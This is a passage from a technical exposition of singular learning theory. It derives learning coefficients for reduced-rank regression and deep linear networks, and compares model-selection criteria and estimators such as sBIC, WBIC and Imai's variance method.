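Near this point, splitting off the ranks of both matrices leaves 14 plain squares and one product, ‖v‖²‖u‖², where u holds the four incoming weights of the idle direction and v holds its four outgoing weights. Each factor of the product has λ = 4/2 = 2, and when two factors tie, their multiplicities add, so the local values are λ = 14/2 + 2 = 9 and m = 2. Where two neighbouring values of a don't tie, u and v have different numbers of entries, and the one with fewer entries determines the product's contribution to λ,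 with multiplicity 1.

### Why counting gives only an upper bound

The tube argument uses the fact that the loss grows no faster than the squared distance from the optimal set. The loss may grow more slowly, in which case some nearly optimal weights lie outside the tube.

Kurumadani gives an example with coins. The model picks one of two coins, with probabilities 1/2 + τ and 1/2 − τ, and tosses it twice. Each observation is the number of heads. The three parameters are τ and each coin's probability of heads. The data come from a single fair coin. Near the point where both coins are fair and τ = 0, the optimal set is a line, because two fair coins reproduce the data for any τ. The line has codimension 2, so λ ≤ 2/2 = 1.

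Let x be the shift in the average chance of heads, and let y be how far the coins differ when that average is fixed. The distribution changes in proportion to x but only in proportion to y², so for τ near 0, K is equivalent to x² + y⁴. The x² term contributes 1/2 to λ and the y⁴ term contributes 1/4, so λ is 3/4, below the upper bound of 1 given by counting parameters.

Kurumadani derives a general formula that covers such cases. Let c be the codimension of the optimal set at a smooth point, and let k be the number of directions in which the loss is quadratic. If the loss grows as a power 2q in the other c − k directions, then, under some conditions on the derivatives, the local value is

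λ = k/2 + (c − k)/(2q).

For the coins, c = 2, k = 1 and q = 2.

For products of matrices, the loss is quadratic in all c(a) directions at a typical point of each piece, so the local λ there is exactly c(a)/2. But all the pieces pass through the origin, where the loss has no quadratic terms. The dimension count does not rule out a smaller local λ at the origin, which would lower the global λ.

### Blow-ups

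A blow-up is a change of coordinates that pulls a singular point or set apart. We choose some of the variables and call the set where they all vanish the centre. For each chosen variable u, there is a substitution, called a chart, that writes every other chosen variable as u times a new variable. Where u is the largest chosen variable in absolute value, the new variables in its chart lie between −1 and 1, so the charts together cover everything near the centre. In the plane, blowing up the origin gives the charts y = xy′ and x = yx′. In the first chart, y′ is the slope of a line through the origin, so lines that met at the origin become separate.

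Each substitution also multiplies the volume element by |u|^(c−1), because c − 1 of the c chosen variables gain a factor of u.

The aim is to reach charts in which K is a positive function times u_1^(k_1)⋯u_d^(k_d), and the volume factor is a positive function times |u_1^(h_1)⋯u_d^(h_d)|. Up to the positive functions, the zeta function in each chart is then a product of one-variable integrals. The integral of u^(kz+h) from 0 to 1 is 1/(kz + h + 1), which has a pole at z = −(h + 1)/k. Thus λ is the smallest ratio (h_j + 1)/k_j in any chart, and m is the largest number of variables in a single chart that attain this minimum.

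For a network with widths 1, 1 and 1 and a true value of zero, no blow-up is necessary because K is already the product a²b². The volume factor is 1, so both variables have the ratio 1/2, which again gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The function x² + y⁴ takes two blow-ups. After the first, the chart y = xy′ has the form we want, but the chart x = yx′ gives y²(x′² + y²), which is not yet a product of powers where x′ and y both vanish. Blowing up that point finishes the job:

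| Substitutions | K, up to a positive factor | Volume factor | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = xy′ | x² | x | 1 |
| x = yx′, then y = x′y″ | x′⁴y″² | x′²y″ | 3/4 and 1 |
| x = yx′, then x′ = yx″ | y⁴ | y² | 3/4 |

The smallest ratio is 3/4 and no chart contains it twice, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1.

Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a finite number of blow-ups can bring any polynomial into this form. His theorem doesn't give a list of centres that works for matrices of every size, and with a bad rule for choosing centres, the blow-ups may never end. Hirose mentions one that always blows up the variables with the lowest powers and runs forever on some sums of two products.

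Aoyagi and Watanabe also couldn't look up λ in the mathematical literature. Algebraic geometers usually work over the complex numbers, where the corresponding threshold of a single function is never more than 1. Aoyagi notes that the geometers' results don't carry over directly to real parameters.

### A network with widths 2, 2 and 2

A network with two units in every layer and a true matrix of zero shows how blow-ups handle products of matrices. Its weight matrices are W_1 = [x_1 x_2; x_3 x_4] and W_2 = [y_1 y_2; y_3 y_4]. The dimension count gives c(0) = 4, c(1) = 3 and c(2) = 4, so λ is at most 3/2.

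First blow up the set W_1 = 0. In the chart of x_1, set x_1 = u and x_i = ux_i′ for the other three entries. The volume factor is u³, and K acquires a factor u². What remains is the squared size of W_2 times [1 x_2′; x_3′ x_4′]. The entry 1 makes the splitting step possible. Define

p = y_1 + y_2x_3′,  q = y_3 + y_4x_3′,  δ = x_4′ − x_2′x_3′.

The first column of the product is (p, q) and the second is (px_2′ + y_2δ, qx_2′ + y_4δ). By the ideal lemma, we can drop the multiples of p and q from the second column. With p, q and δ replacing y_1, y_3 and x_4′, which leaves volumes unchanged, K is equivalent to

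u²(p² + q² + δ²y_2² + δ²y_4²).

We next blow up p = q = δ = 0. In the chart of p, we substitute p = v, q = vq′ and δ = vδ′. K becomes u²v²(1 + q′² + δ′²(y_2² + y_4²)), where the factor in parentheses is always positive, and the volume factor is u³v². The ratios are 4/2 = 2 for u and 3/2 for v. The chart of q gives the same result.

In the chart of δ, we set δ = v, p = vp′ and q = vq′, so K becomes u²v²(p′² + q′² + y_2² + y_4²). One more blow-up is needed, at p′ = q′ = y_2 = y_4 = 0, and it introduces a new variable w in each resulting chart. K is then u²v²w² times a positive function, and the volume factor is u³v²w³. The ratios are 2 for u, 3/2 for v and 2 for w.

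The remaining charts of the first blow-up differ only in the order of the rows and columns. The smallest ratio in any chart is 3/2, and it never occurs twice in the same chart, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1. For comparison, half the parameter count is 4. The three ratios are half of c(0), c(1) and c(2), so even though the origin is the most singular point, it adds no smaller ratio.

### All widths

Aoyagi and Watanabe proved the theorem with recursive blow-ups, in which each step leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Aoyagi's 2004 grant report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, outlines the method. One way to arrange the recursion is to extend the calculation for widths 2, 2 and 2.

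Blow up W_1 = 0 and write W_1 = u_0W_1′, where one entry of W_1′ is 1. The centre sets d_0d_1 = c(0) variables to zero, so the ratio of u_0 is c(0)/2. The splitting step, applied with rank 1, turns one column of W_2W_1′ into a vector p_1 of d_2 new coordinates. The rest reduces to a product of smaller matrices, V_2V_1, with one fewer input and one fewer hidden unit. Up to constant factors,

K = u_0²(‖p_1‖² + ‖V_2V_1‖²).

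We next blow up the set where p_1 and V_1 both vanish. These have d_2 + (d_0 − 1)(d_1 − 1) = c(1) entries in total, so the new variable u_1 has the ratio c(1)/2. In the chart of an entry of p_1, the remaining factor is positive, so no further blow-up is needed. In the chart of an entry of V_1, the rescaled V_1 again contains a 1, so we can split off another column.

After *a* rounds, we have *a* vectors of d_2 coordinates each, and the remaining part of W_1 has (d_0 − *a*)(d_1 − *a*) entries. The next blow-up therefore involves c(*a*) variables and gives the ratio c(*a*)/2. When W_1 has no rows or no columns left, only a sum of plain squares remains, and a final blow-up resolves it.

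The charts that go through every round contain all the ratios c(0)/2, c(1)/2 and so on. The charts that stop earlier contain only some of these ratios, so they add no smaller one. Therefore λ is half the minimum of c(a), and m is the number of values of a that attain this minimum. There are at most two such values, because c(a) is a parabola and can't take its smallest value at three whole numbers. For the 6-4-5 network with a true matrix of zero, the ratios are 12, 10, 9, 9 and 10, so λ = 9 and m = 2.

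The equality between λ and half the codimension of the optimal set also holds for deeper networks.

A proof of this kind has to check every chart, because a ratio found in one chart gives only an upper bound on λ. Another chart might contain a smaller ratio.

### Checks by other methods

Kurumadani tested the formula for smooth points on a network with widths 1, 2 and 2 and true rank 1. The true matrix is a column of two numbers, and the product W_2W_1 has to match both. Kurumadani shows that at every optimum these two conditions can serve as coordinates in which the loss is quadratic. With c = k = 2 and q = 1, the formula gives λ = 1 and m = 1, which agree with the 2005 theorem. For comparison, half the parameter count is 3. The value of λ is exact because the method covers every optimum here. However, this case is easy because the input layer has no spare width, so nothing is left after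 splitting off the true rank. The check confirms the contribution of the true rank but does not test the part of the theorem that needs blow-ups.

Hirose's comparison covers networks that have spare units in every layer. It uses an upper bound on λ that applies to any polynomial. The bound comes from a box of nearly optimal weights, defined by |w_j| < ε^(q_j) for every weight w_j, where each q_j ≥ 0. The volume of the box is proportional to ε raised to the sum of the q_j. If every term of K is at most of order ε inside the box, this sum is an upper bound on λ. A linear program finds the smallest such sum, which is the bound Hirose uses.

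Hirose split off the true rank, then applied the bound to networks with five inputs, five outputs and true rank 2. Each of the 16 plain squares requires q = 1/2, so together they contribute 8. Each spare hidden unit has three incoming and three outgoing weights, and making all their products small adds at least 3/2. The bound is therefore 8 + 1.5(d_1 − 2).

| Hidden width d_1 | Exact λ | Hirose's bound | Half the parameter count |
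|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 11 | 20 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 | 30 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 35 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 17 | 40 |

The bound is exact when there is at most one spare hidden unit. With more, the bound keeps rising by 1.5 per unit while λ levels off, but it stays well below half the parameter count. Comparing the 2005 formula with an upper bound can only detect values that are too high, and here the formula never exceeds the bound.

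The gap comes from cancellation between hidden units. Take one input, two hidden units, one output and a true value of zero, so that K is (x_1y_1 + x_2y_2)². In the best box, each unit's contribution to the output is small by itself, and the bound is 1. The exact value is 1/2, because the two contributions can also be large and cancel, so many more weights are nearly optimal.

Hirose's blow-ups only rescale the original coordinates, so they never introduce a combination such as δ = x_4′ − x_2′x_3′, which made the calculation for widths 2, 2 and 2 work. In the table, the gap is exactly a(s_1 − a)/2, where a minimizes the dimension count. This is half the number of free choices that a count of individually silent units leaves out.

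## Rank selection and the first estimates checked against the formula

Fitting a reduced-rank regression requires choosing the hidden width d_1, which caps the rank of the fitted matrix. Bayesian model selection compares the free energies of the candidate widths, and the 2005 formula gives the λ log n term in each. But λ depends on the true rank, which the statistician is trying to find.

### Why BIC chooses ranks that are too small

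BIC avoids the problem by using a penalty that ignores the true rank. In practice, statisticians don't even count all the weights. They count the dimension of the set of matrices with rank at most d_1, which is d_1(d_0 + d_2 − d_1), so the symmetry of the hidden layer has already dropped out. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, list the exact values of λ for three inputs and five outputs, which we can compare with half this dimension:

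| Hidden width | Half the dimension | λ at r = 0 | λ at r = 1 | λ at r = 2 | λ at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | | |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | |
| 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

BIC's penalty matches the one based on the learning coefficient only when the true rank equals the hidden width, and it is too large when the hidden layer is wider than necessary. With enough data BIC still finds the right rank, because the benefit of fitting a real direction grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only as log n. In smaller samples it tends to drop real but weak directions.

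### The singular BIC

Looking up λ from the rank of the fitted matrix does not work, because noise contributes to every available direction. The fitted matrix therefore almost always has rank exactly d_1, and the resulting λ gives BIC's penalty. Averaging λ over the posterior of a single model fails for the same reason.

Drton and Plummer average over the possible true ranks instead. For hidden width h and true rank r, let A(h, r) be the maximum likelihood at width h times (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ, with λ and m from the 2005 formula. This approximates the marginal likelihood of width h if the true rank is r. Now let Z_h be the average of A(h, 0), …, A(h, h), weighted by how probable each true rank is. If all widths are equally probable beforehand, these weights are proportional to the marginal likelihoods of widths 0 to h, which are the unknowns. Drton and Plummer put Z_0, …, Z_h in their place:

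Z_h · (Z_0 + … + Z_h) = A(h, 0)Z_0 + … + A(h, h)Z_h.

For h = 0 this gives Z_0 = A(0, 0). Once Z_0 to Z_(h−1) are known, the equation for Z_h is quadratic and has exactly one positive solution, so we can solve the equations in order. The singular BIC (sBIC) of width h is log Z_h, and we select the width with the highest sBIC.

Drton and Plummer motivate these equations heuristically but don't derive them. They do prove that, under conditions that reduced-rank regression meets, sBIC selects the true rank as n grows and stays within a bounded distance of the logarithm of the true marginal likelihood. Ordinary BIC lacks the second property in singular models.

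The smallest case shows how the penalty adapts. With three inputs, five outputs and n = 100, compare width 1 with width 0, a model that always predicts zero. Set the score of width 0 to zero. BIC's penalty for width 1 is 3.5 · log 100 = 16.1, whatever the data. The outcome depends on how much width 1 improves the log-likelihood:

| Gain in log-likelihood | BIC score | sBIC score | sBIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
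| 5 | −11.1 | −2.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | −6.1 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| 30 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 16.1 |

Noise alone typically produces a gain of about 5. When the gain is small, a true rank of 0 is plausible and sBIC's penalty is close to 1.5 · log 100 = 6.9. As the evidence for rank 1 grows, the penalty rises to BIC's value. sBIC selects width 1 once the gain exceeds 7.6, while BIC does so only once it exceeds 16.1.

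Drton and Plummer tested both criteria on networks with 15 inputs and 10 outputs, running 200 simulations at each sample size. The true matrix had rank 5, with singular values 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. At n = 300, sBIC found rank 5 in the vast majority of runs, while BIC chose 3 or 4 in almost all of them. At n = 1,000, each criterion was wrong in only two of the 200 runs, with BIC choosing rank 4 and sBIC choosing rank 6.

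The formula explains these results. At n = 300, the weakest direction improves the log-likelihood by about 300 · 0.4²/2 = 24, plus several units from fitted noise. Going from width 4 to width 5 raises BIC's penalty by 8 · log 300 = 46, so BIC leaves the direction out. If the true rank were 4, λ would rise only from 42 to 45, so sBIC requires a gain of only about 18. The next direction up, with singular value 0.6, improves the log-likelihood by about 54. BIC's penalty for it is 51, so BIC sometimes selects 3 and sometimes 4. The milder penalty also explains why sBIC occasionally overshoots. At n = 1,000, fitting pure noise with a sixth hidden unit improves the log-likelihood by about 11 on average, and the gain occasionally exceeds the 18 that sBIC requires.

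The main limitation of sBIC is that it needs λ and m, or at least good bounds on them, for every pair of model and true distribution. Statisticians are still working these values out model by model. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, October 2026) derives them for a model of test answers that treats question difficulty and respondent ability as unknown, partly for use in sBIC.

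### Estimating λ by raising the temperature

In 2012, Watanabe introduced a way to estimate the free energy from samples without a formula for λ. His widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) uses a flattened posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Physicists call β an inverse temperature. A smaller β spreads the samples further from the best parameters.

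Let E_β be the average of nL_n(w), the total loss on the sample, over this flattened posterior, which is the ordinary posterior at β = 1 and the prior at β = 0. The free energy F_n is the area under the curve of E_β from β = 0 to β = 1. E_β falls as β rises, so it equals F_n at exactly one β. If we knew that β, we could compute the free energy from samples at that one temperature.

Flattening the likelihood has roughly the effect of reducing the sample size from n to nβ. The integral of the flattened likelihood is therefore about e^(−nβL_n(w_0)) times (nβ)^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors. Taking the logarithm, differentiating with respect to β and changing the sign gives

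E_β ≈ nL_n(w_0) + λ/β.

The free energy is about nL_n(w_0) + λ log n, so it matches E_β when β = 1/log n. WBIC is E_β at this β, which is about 0.16 for n = 500.

The same relation yields λ. Measuring E_β at two temperatures and subtracting removes the unknown nL_n(w_0):

estimated λ = (E_(β_1) − E_(β_2)) / (1/β_1 − 1/β_2).

Both temperatures have to be high, with β proportional to 1/log n, so that λ/β grows faster than the random fluctuations. In general, E_β contains a random term of order √(log n), so the error in λ shrinks only as 1/√(log n). Squaring the sample size from 500 to 250,000 would reduce that error by less than a third. Watanabe showed that this term vanishes for reduced-rank regression. After a resolution of singularities turns K into a product of powers, the noise is multiplied by a square root of K. In this model that root changes sign across the optimal set, and the contributions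 from the two sides cancel. This makes the model a favourable test, so success on it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on other models.

Watanabe's experiment used six inputs, six outputs, a true matrix of rank 3 and hidden widths from 1 to 6. He drew 100 data sets of size n = 500 and sampled with the Metropolis method, which proposes random steps and accepts or rejects each according to how it changes the posterior density. He sampled only at β_1 = 1/log n and reweighted those samples to get the average at β_2 = 1.5/log n.

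| Hidden width | Exact λ | m | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 | 12 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 | 30 |
| 6 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 | 36 |

At widths 1 and 2, the network cannot reproduce the true matrix, and λ is half the dimension of the set of matrices it can produce. The estimates are within 3% of the exact values at every width. Half the parameter count, by comparison, is more than twice the exact value at width 6. From width 4 on, though, the mean estimates are too low by 0.26 to 0.47. With 100 data sets, the standard errors are below 0.1, so chance can't explain the gap. Watanabe attributes it to terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the log log n term when m = 2.

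WBIC chose width 3 for all 100 data sets. On average, width 2 scored about 3,000 worse than width 3, and width 4 only 6.8 worse. Drton and Plummer also ran WBIC in their harder test, where its chosen ranks varied more than sBIC's. They used the default prior from Watanabe's code and noted that a prior tuned to the problem would probably help.

A small later check agreed less closely with the formula. For three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and true rank 3, Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, report an estimate of 6.33 for λ, whose exact value is 6. They also object that WBIC in effect re-estimates λ even when a formula already gives it, and propose a criterion that uses the exact value when it is known.

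### Two later estimators

Watanabe's estimator requires a choice of two temperatures. If they are close together, the difference between the two averages is small compared with the sampling noise. Imai removed this choice in 2019 by using the variance of the loss at one temperature. In the flattened posterior, β times the excess loss roughly follows a gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean and variance both equal λ. Measuring the mean requires the unknown loss of the best parameter, but the variance does not depend on that loss. Imai's estimate is therefore β² times the variance of the total log-likelihood over the posterior samples, with β = 1/log n.

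Imai simulated 100 data sets for each combination of hidden width and true rank and averaged the estimates. The exact values match a network with six inputs and six outputs. (The text gives the sample size as 10,000, the caption of the results as 2,000.) Each cell gives the exact value, with the error of the average estimate in brackets:

| Hidden width | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
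| 1 | 5.5 (0.00) | | | | |
| 2 | 8 (−0.09) | 10 (+0.01) | | | |
| 3 | 10 (−0.08) | 12 (−0.25) | 13.5 (−0.01) | | |
| 4 | 12 (−0.25) | 13.5 (−0.20) | 15 (−0.21) | 16 (+0.02) | |
| 5 | 13.5 (−0.18) | 15 (−0.35) | 16 (−0.19) | 17 (−0.21) | 17.5 (−0.15) |

The largest error is 0.35. As in Watanabe's experiment, the errors are systematic. The estimate is too low in all ten cases with surplus hidden units. The average shortfall is 0.23 where the 2005 formula gives a multiplicity of m = 2 and 0.16 where it gives m = 1, so the multiplicity seems to explain only part of the shortfall.

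Errors of this size hardly matter for choosing a rank. Imai replaced the exact values in sBIC with the estimates and ran 200 simulations each at sample sizes of 10, 20 and 50. The two versions performed about equally well, and both did better than WBIC. Statisticians can therefore use sBIC for models without a formula, but they must first simulate data from each candidate model.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, keep WBIC but replace the calculation at a second temperature with one that uses the ordinary posterior (β = 1). They sum the training loss of the Bayesian prediction from this posterior. The total differs from nL_n(w_0) by a bounded amount, so subtracting it from WBIC leaves roughly λ log n, and dividing by log n gives the estimate of λ.

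They did not test it on reduced-rank regression. Their main singular test fits a mixture of two Poisson distributions to data from a single one, where λ = 0.75. The results for n = 750, from 300 estimates per method, were:

| Estimator | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe, β_2 = 1.5β_1 | 0.777 | 0.0530 |
| Watanabe, β_2 = 5β_1 | 0.773 | 0.0075 |
| Imai | 0.754 | 0.0172 |
| Takio and Suzuki | 0.758 | 0.0043 |

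Takio and Suzuki's estimator is also less sensitive to bad sampling runs. In a test on a Gaussian mixture with λ = 1.25, one faulty run raised Imai's estimate to 4.07 but theirs only to 1.59. Imai's estimator is more sensitive because it uses a variance, which squares the deviation of each stray sample, rather than an average. It is less clear whether the advantage carries over to reduced-rank regression, because the bounded terms that the method ignores are divided only by log n and could well be larger in a model with λ = 15 than in one with λ = 0.75.

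### Maximum likelihood and variational Bayes

These estimators all measure λ by sampling from a posterior. Most people fit networks in other ways, and λ then does not give the prediction error. Fukumizu showed in 1999 that surplus hidden units increase the prediction error of maximum likelihood. For the 6-4-5 network with a true matrix of zero, the maximum likelihood error is 14.8/n and the Bayesian error is 9/n.

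Maximum likelihood depends only on which functions a model can produce, whereas λ also depends on how much of the parameter space produces each one. Suppose y is wx plus noise in one model and w³x plus noise in another, and the true slope is zero. Both models can produce every slope, so maximum likelihood gives the same predictions for both. But λ is 1/2 in the first model and 1/6 in the second, because a much wider range of w gives a slope near zero in the second.

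Reduced-rank regression behaves similarly. With six inputs and five outputs, a hidden layer of width 5 can represent every matrix, so maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares at width 5 and above, with an error of 15/n. If the true matrix is zero, λ is 10.5 at width 5 and reaches 15 only at width 10.

Watanabe's theory explains why maximum likelihood can perform so poorly. Noise in the sample makes some settings of the weights near each optimal one fit slightly better than the truth. Maximum likelihood picks the largest such improvement anywhere along the optimal set, however small the region where it occurs. The posterior instead weights each region by its volume, which λ measures.

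Stopping training early avoids part of the prediction error that a surplus hidden unit adds. Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, trained linear networks with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs by gradient descent on the full data set, and averaged the results over 100 runs. When the true map needed the hidden unit, the prediction error did not rise markedly late in training. When the unit was surplus, the error reached a minimum partway through training and then rose to that of the maximum likelihood estimate.

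Fukumizu analyzes the case of equally many inputs and outputs and attributes the rise to the surplus units. A fully trained surplus unit fits one of the strongest directions of the noise. Strong and weak noise directions differ in size only by about 1/√n, so gradient descent takes a long time to separate them. Until then, the unit fits a mixture of strong and weak directions and picks up less noise in total. The error therefore depends on when training stops, which λ does not capture.

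Variational Bayes is closer to the full Bayesian method but takes much less computation. It replaces the posterior with the nearest distribution of a simpler form, here one in which W_1 and W_2 are independent. *Variational Bayes Solution of Linear Neural Networks and Its Generalization Performance* (2007) examines how well this works for two-layer linear networks.

Suppose that the sample is large, the noise has variance 1, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Let k be the larger of d_0 and d_2. In the solution, each singular value s of the least-squares matrix that the network keeps becomes s(1 − k/(ns²)), or zero if that is negative. This is the same type of shrinkage as in Nakajima and Watanabe's empirical Bayes method. For the 6-4-5 network with a true matrix of zero, it removes most of the noise, and the error is between 3/n and 4/n, well below the Bayesian 9/n. Exact Bayesian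 prediction is the best on average over its prior, but it need not be the best at every true matrix. Variational Bayes does worse where true directions are about as weak as the noise, because it may set them to zero.

The two methods agree more closely on free energy than on error. If the two layers are independent, the smallest penalty for keeping the output near zero comes from holding all 20 outgoing weights near zero. The variational free energy therefore grows as 10 log n, close to the exact 9 log n. At true rank 4, both methods have an error of about 14/n, but the variational free energy grows as 22 log n and the exact one as 14 log n. Moving along the 16 symmetry directions requires changing W_1 and W_2 together, which an approximation with independent layers can't represent, so its coefficient of log n is half the parameter count.

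## The 2024 formula for linear networks of any depth

The 2005 formula covers networks with two weight matrices. Adding a third matrix doesn't always change which functions a network can compute, but it generally changes λ. In 2024 Aoyagi published the first exact values for any number of matrices, after resolving the singularities of the loss for all widths and true ranks.

### From the widths to λ

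Splitting off the true rank works at any depth, so λ is again r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2 plus a term that depends only on the spare widths d_i − r. Aoyagi restates the theorem in the 2025 paper on linear and ReLU networks, with the layers numbered from the output backwards. Numbered from the input, the calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract r from every width and sort the results, so that t_0 ≤ t_1 ≤ … ≤ t_L.
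2. Find the largest ℓ for which t_0 + … + t_ℓ ≥ ℓ·t_ℓ. The layers with spare widths t_0 to t_ℓ are the active ones. Let T be the sum of these spare widths.
3. Divide T by ℓ and let a be the remainder, or let a = ℓ if there is no remainder.
4. Then

λ = r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2 + [T²/ℓ − (t_0² + … + t_ℓ²) + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ]/4,

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

The inequality in step 2 always holds for ℓ = 1. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that once it fails, it also fails for every larger ℓ, so we can add one width at a time and stop at the first failure.

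For example, take the 6-4-5 network with a true matrix of zero and insert another hidden layer of width h just before the output. For h = 5 the sorted widths are 4, 5, 5 and 6. All four are active because their sum, 20, is at least 3·6. Dividing 20 by 3 leaves a = 2, so λ = (400/3 − 102 + 2/3)/4 = 8 and m = 2·1 + 1 = 3. Other choices of h give:

| Added width h | Weights | Active widths | λ | m |
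|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 100 | 924 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 87 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 78 | 4, 5, 6, 6 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 69 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 60 | 4, 4, 5, 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 51 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5.5 | 1 |

A layer wider than T/ℓ, here 15/2 = 7.5, is inactive and has no effect on λ or m, even if it adds 880 weights. A narrower layer can lower λ, even when h ≥ 4 and the network can still compute exactly the same matrices as before. At h = 3, the new layer also reduces the highest possible rank from 4 to 3.

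Because of the sorting in step 1, the order of the layers matters only through the term r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2. When the true matrix is zero, a 4-6-5 network has the same λ as the 6-4-5 network, although the 4-6-5 network has 54 weights and the 6-4-5 network has 44.

For two layers, the procedure reduces to the 2005 formula. If the largest spare width exceeds the sum of the other two, only the two smaller ones are active. Then ℓ = 1 and a = 1, and the bracket equals (t_0 + t_1)² − t_0² − t_1² = 2t_0t_1, which divided by 4 is half the product of the two smaller spare widths. Otherwise all three are active and ℓ = 2. The term a(ℓ − a)/ℓ is then 1/2 if T is odd and zero if T is even, which reproduces the rounding in the 2005 formula. T is odd exactly when d_0 + d_1 + d_2 + r is odd, and then a = 1 and m = 2. For a single matrix, the procedure gives λ = d_0d_1/2, the value for ordinary regression.

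A chain of single units, where every width is 1, provides a check on m. If the true value is zero, K is proportional to (w_1w_2⋯w_L)², a product of L squares, so the rule for products gives λ = 1/2 and m = L. The procedure gives the same m for L of at least 2, since ℓ = L and T = L + 1, so a = 1 and m = (L − 1) + 1 = L. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi print the multiplicity without the final +1, which can't be right because it would give m = 0 for a single matrix.

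Aoyagi's 2025 paper also shows that adding a bias vector at every layer raises λ by half the number of outputs at any depth, as it does with two layers, and leaves m unchanged. (One sentence in the paper says "inputs" instead of "outputs", but the paper's definitions imply outputs.) In a network with 20 layers of width 10, the biases add 200 parameters and raise λ by 5.

### Ten units in every layer

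If every layer has width 10, the network can compute any 10 × 10 matrix at any depth. Changing the number of layers then leaves the available functions alone and changes only how many weight settings produce each one. The table gives λ, with m in brackets:

| Layers L | Half the parameter count | r = 0 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 (1) | 50 (1) | 50 (1) |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 (1) | 47 (2) | 50 (1) |
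| 3 | 150 | 33.5 (3) | 46 (3) | 50 (1) |
| 5 | 250 | 30 (1) | 45 (1) | 50 (1) |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 (1) | 45 (26) | 50 (1) |
| 20 | 1,000 | 27.5 (101) | 45 (76) | 50 (1) |

As layers are added at true rank 0, λ falls by almost half and stops falling at ten layers. At true rank 5, it falls by only a tenth and stops falling at five layers. At full rank, λ doesn't change with depth.

Lau and colleagues plot λ for random linear networks with up to 800 layers, and λ falls as depth grows. However, their deeper networks also tend to have narrower bottlenecks and lower true ranks, both of which reduce λ. This happens because they draw each width at random between 100 and 2,000, and the true rank at random between zero and the narrowest width. The narrowest width averages about 575 in a network with two layers (three widths) and about 102 in one with 800 layers (801 widths).

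To see why depth alone lowers λ, suppose that the true matrix is zero, so the rank of the partial products W_1, W_2W_1 and so on must fall from 10 to 0 by the last layer. A layer that removes one direction must map it into the space spanned by the images of the surviving directions. Removing the first direction takes one condition, which is that the determinant of the layer's matrix is zero. Removing the second takes two, because the images of the surviving directions now span one dimension fewer. Removing the tenth takes ten, because no other direction survives and all ten coordinates of its image must be zero. If one layer removes several directions, each takes as many conditions as the last of them would take on its own.

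A single matrix has to remove all ten directions, which takes 10·10 = 100 conditions. Two layers can remove five each, which takes 5·5 + 5·10 = 75. Five layers can remove two each, which takes 2·(2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10) = 60. Ten layers can remove one each, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. As in the two-layer case, λ is half the smallest total, so it is 50, 37.5, 30 and 27.5 for one, two, five and ten layers.

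An eleventh layer can't reduce the total, because each layer already removes at most one direction and a direction can't be divided. At true rank 5, only five spare directions have to be removed, so the total stops falling at five layers, and at full rank there are no spare directions to remove.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi express the choice as an optimization over whole numbers. When every spare width is t, we split t into e_1 + … + e_L, where e_i is the number of directions that layer i removes, and minimize

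(t² + e_1² + … + e_L²)/2.

The sum of squares is smallest when the split is as even as possible. When L is at least t, every e_i is 0 or 1, and the minimum is t(t + 1)/2. For a true matrix of zero, depth can therefore reduce λ from t²/2 to a minimum of t(t + 1)/4, slightly more than half its original value. In very wide networks with a fixed number of layers, λ is roughly (1 + 1/L)·t²/4, so adding a second layer achieves about half of the possible reduction.

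Half the parameter count, by contrast, grows by 50 with every layer. Most of the gap comes from the symmetry of the hidden layers, since each new layer adds 100 weights and 100 symmetry directions. At full rank, this symmetry accounts for the whole gap of 50(L − 1), which grows without limit as L increases. At true rank 0 and L = 20, it accounts for 950 of the 972.5, and the loss of rank accounts for the other 22.5.

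### Large multiplicities

When the true matrix is zero, each layer beyond the tenth leaves λ at 27.5 but raises m by 10. Adding layers increases the number of equally good ways to choose which ten lose a direction, and m reflects how these solutions meet.

With a multiplicity this large, the asymptotic formulas become accurate only at very large sample sizes. For L = 20 and n = 10,000, the term λ log n in the free energy is 253, and (m − 1) log log n is 222. The difference is only 31, and the bounded remainder could easily be larger. The two-term formula for the prediction error, λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n), has the same problem. At n = 30, it gives a negative error, which is impossible.

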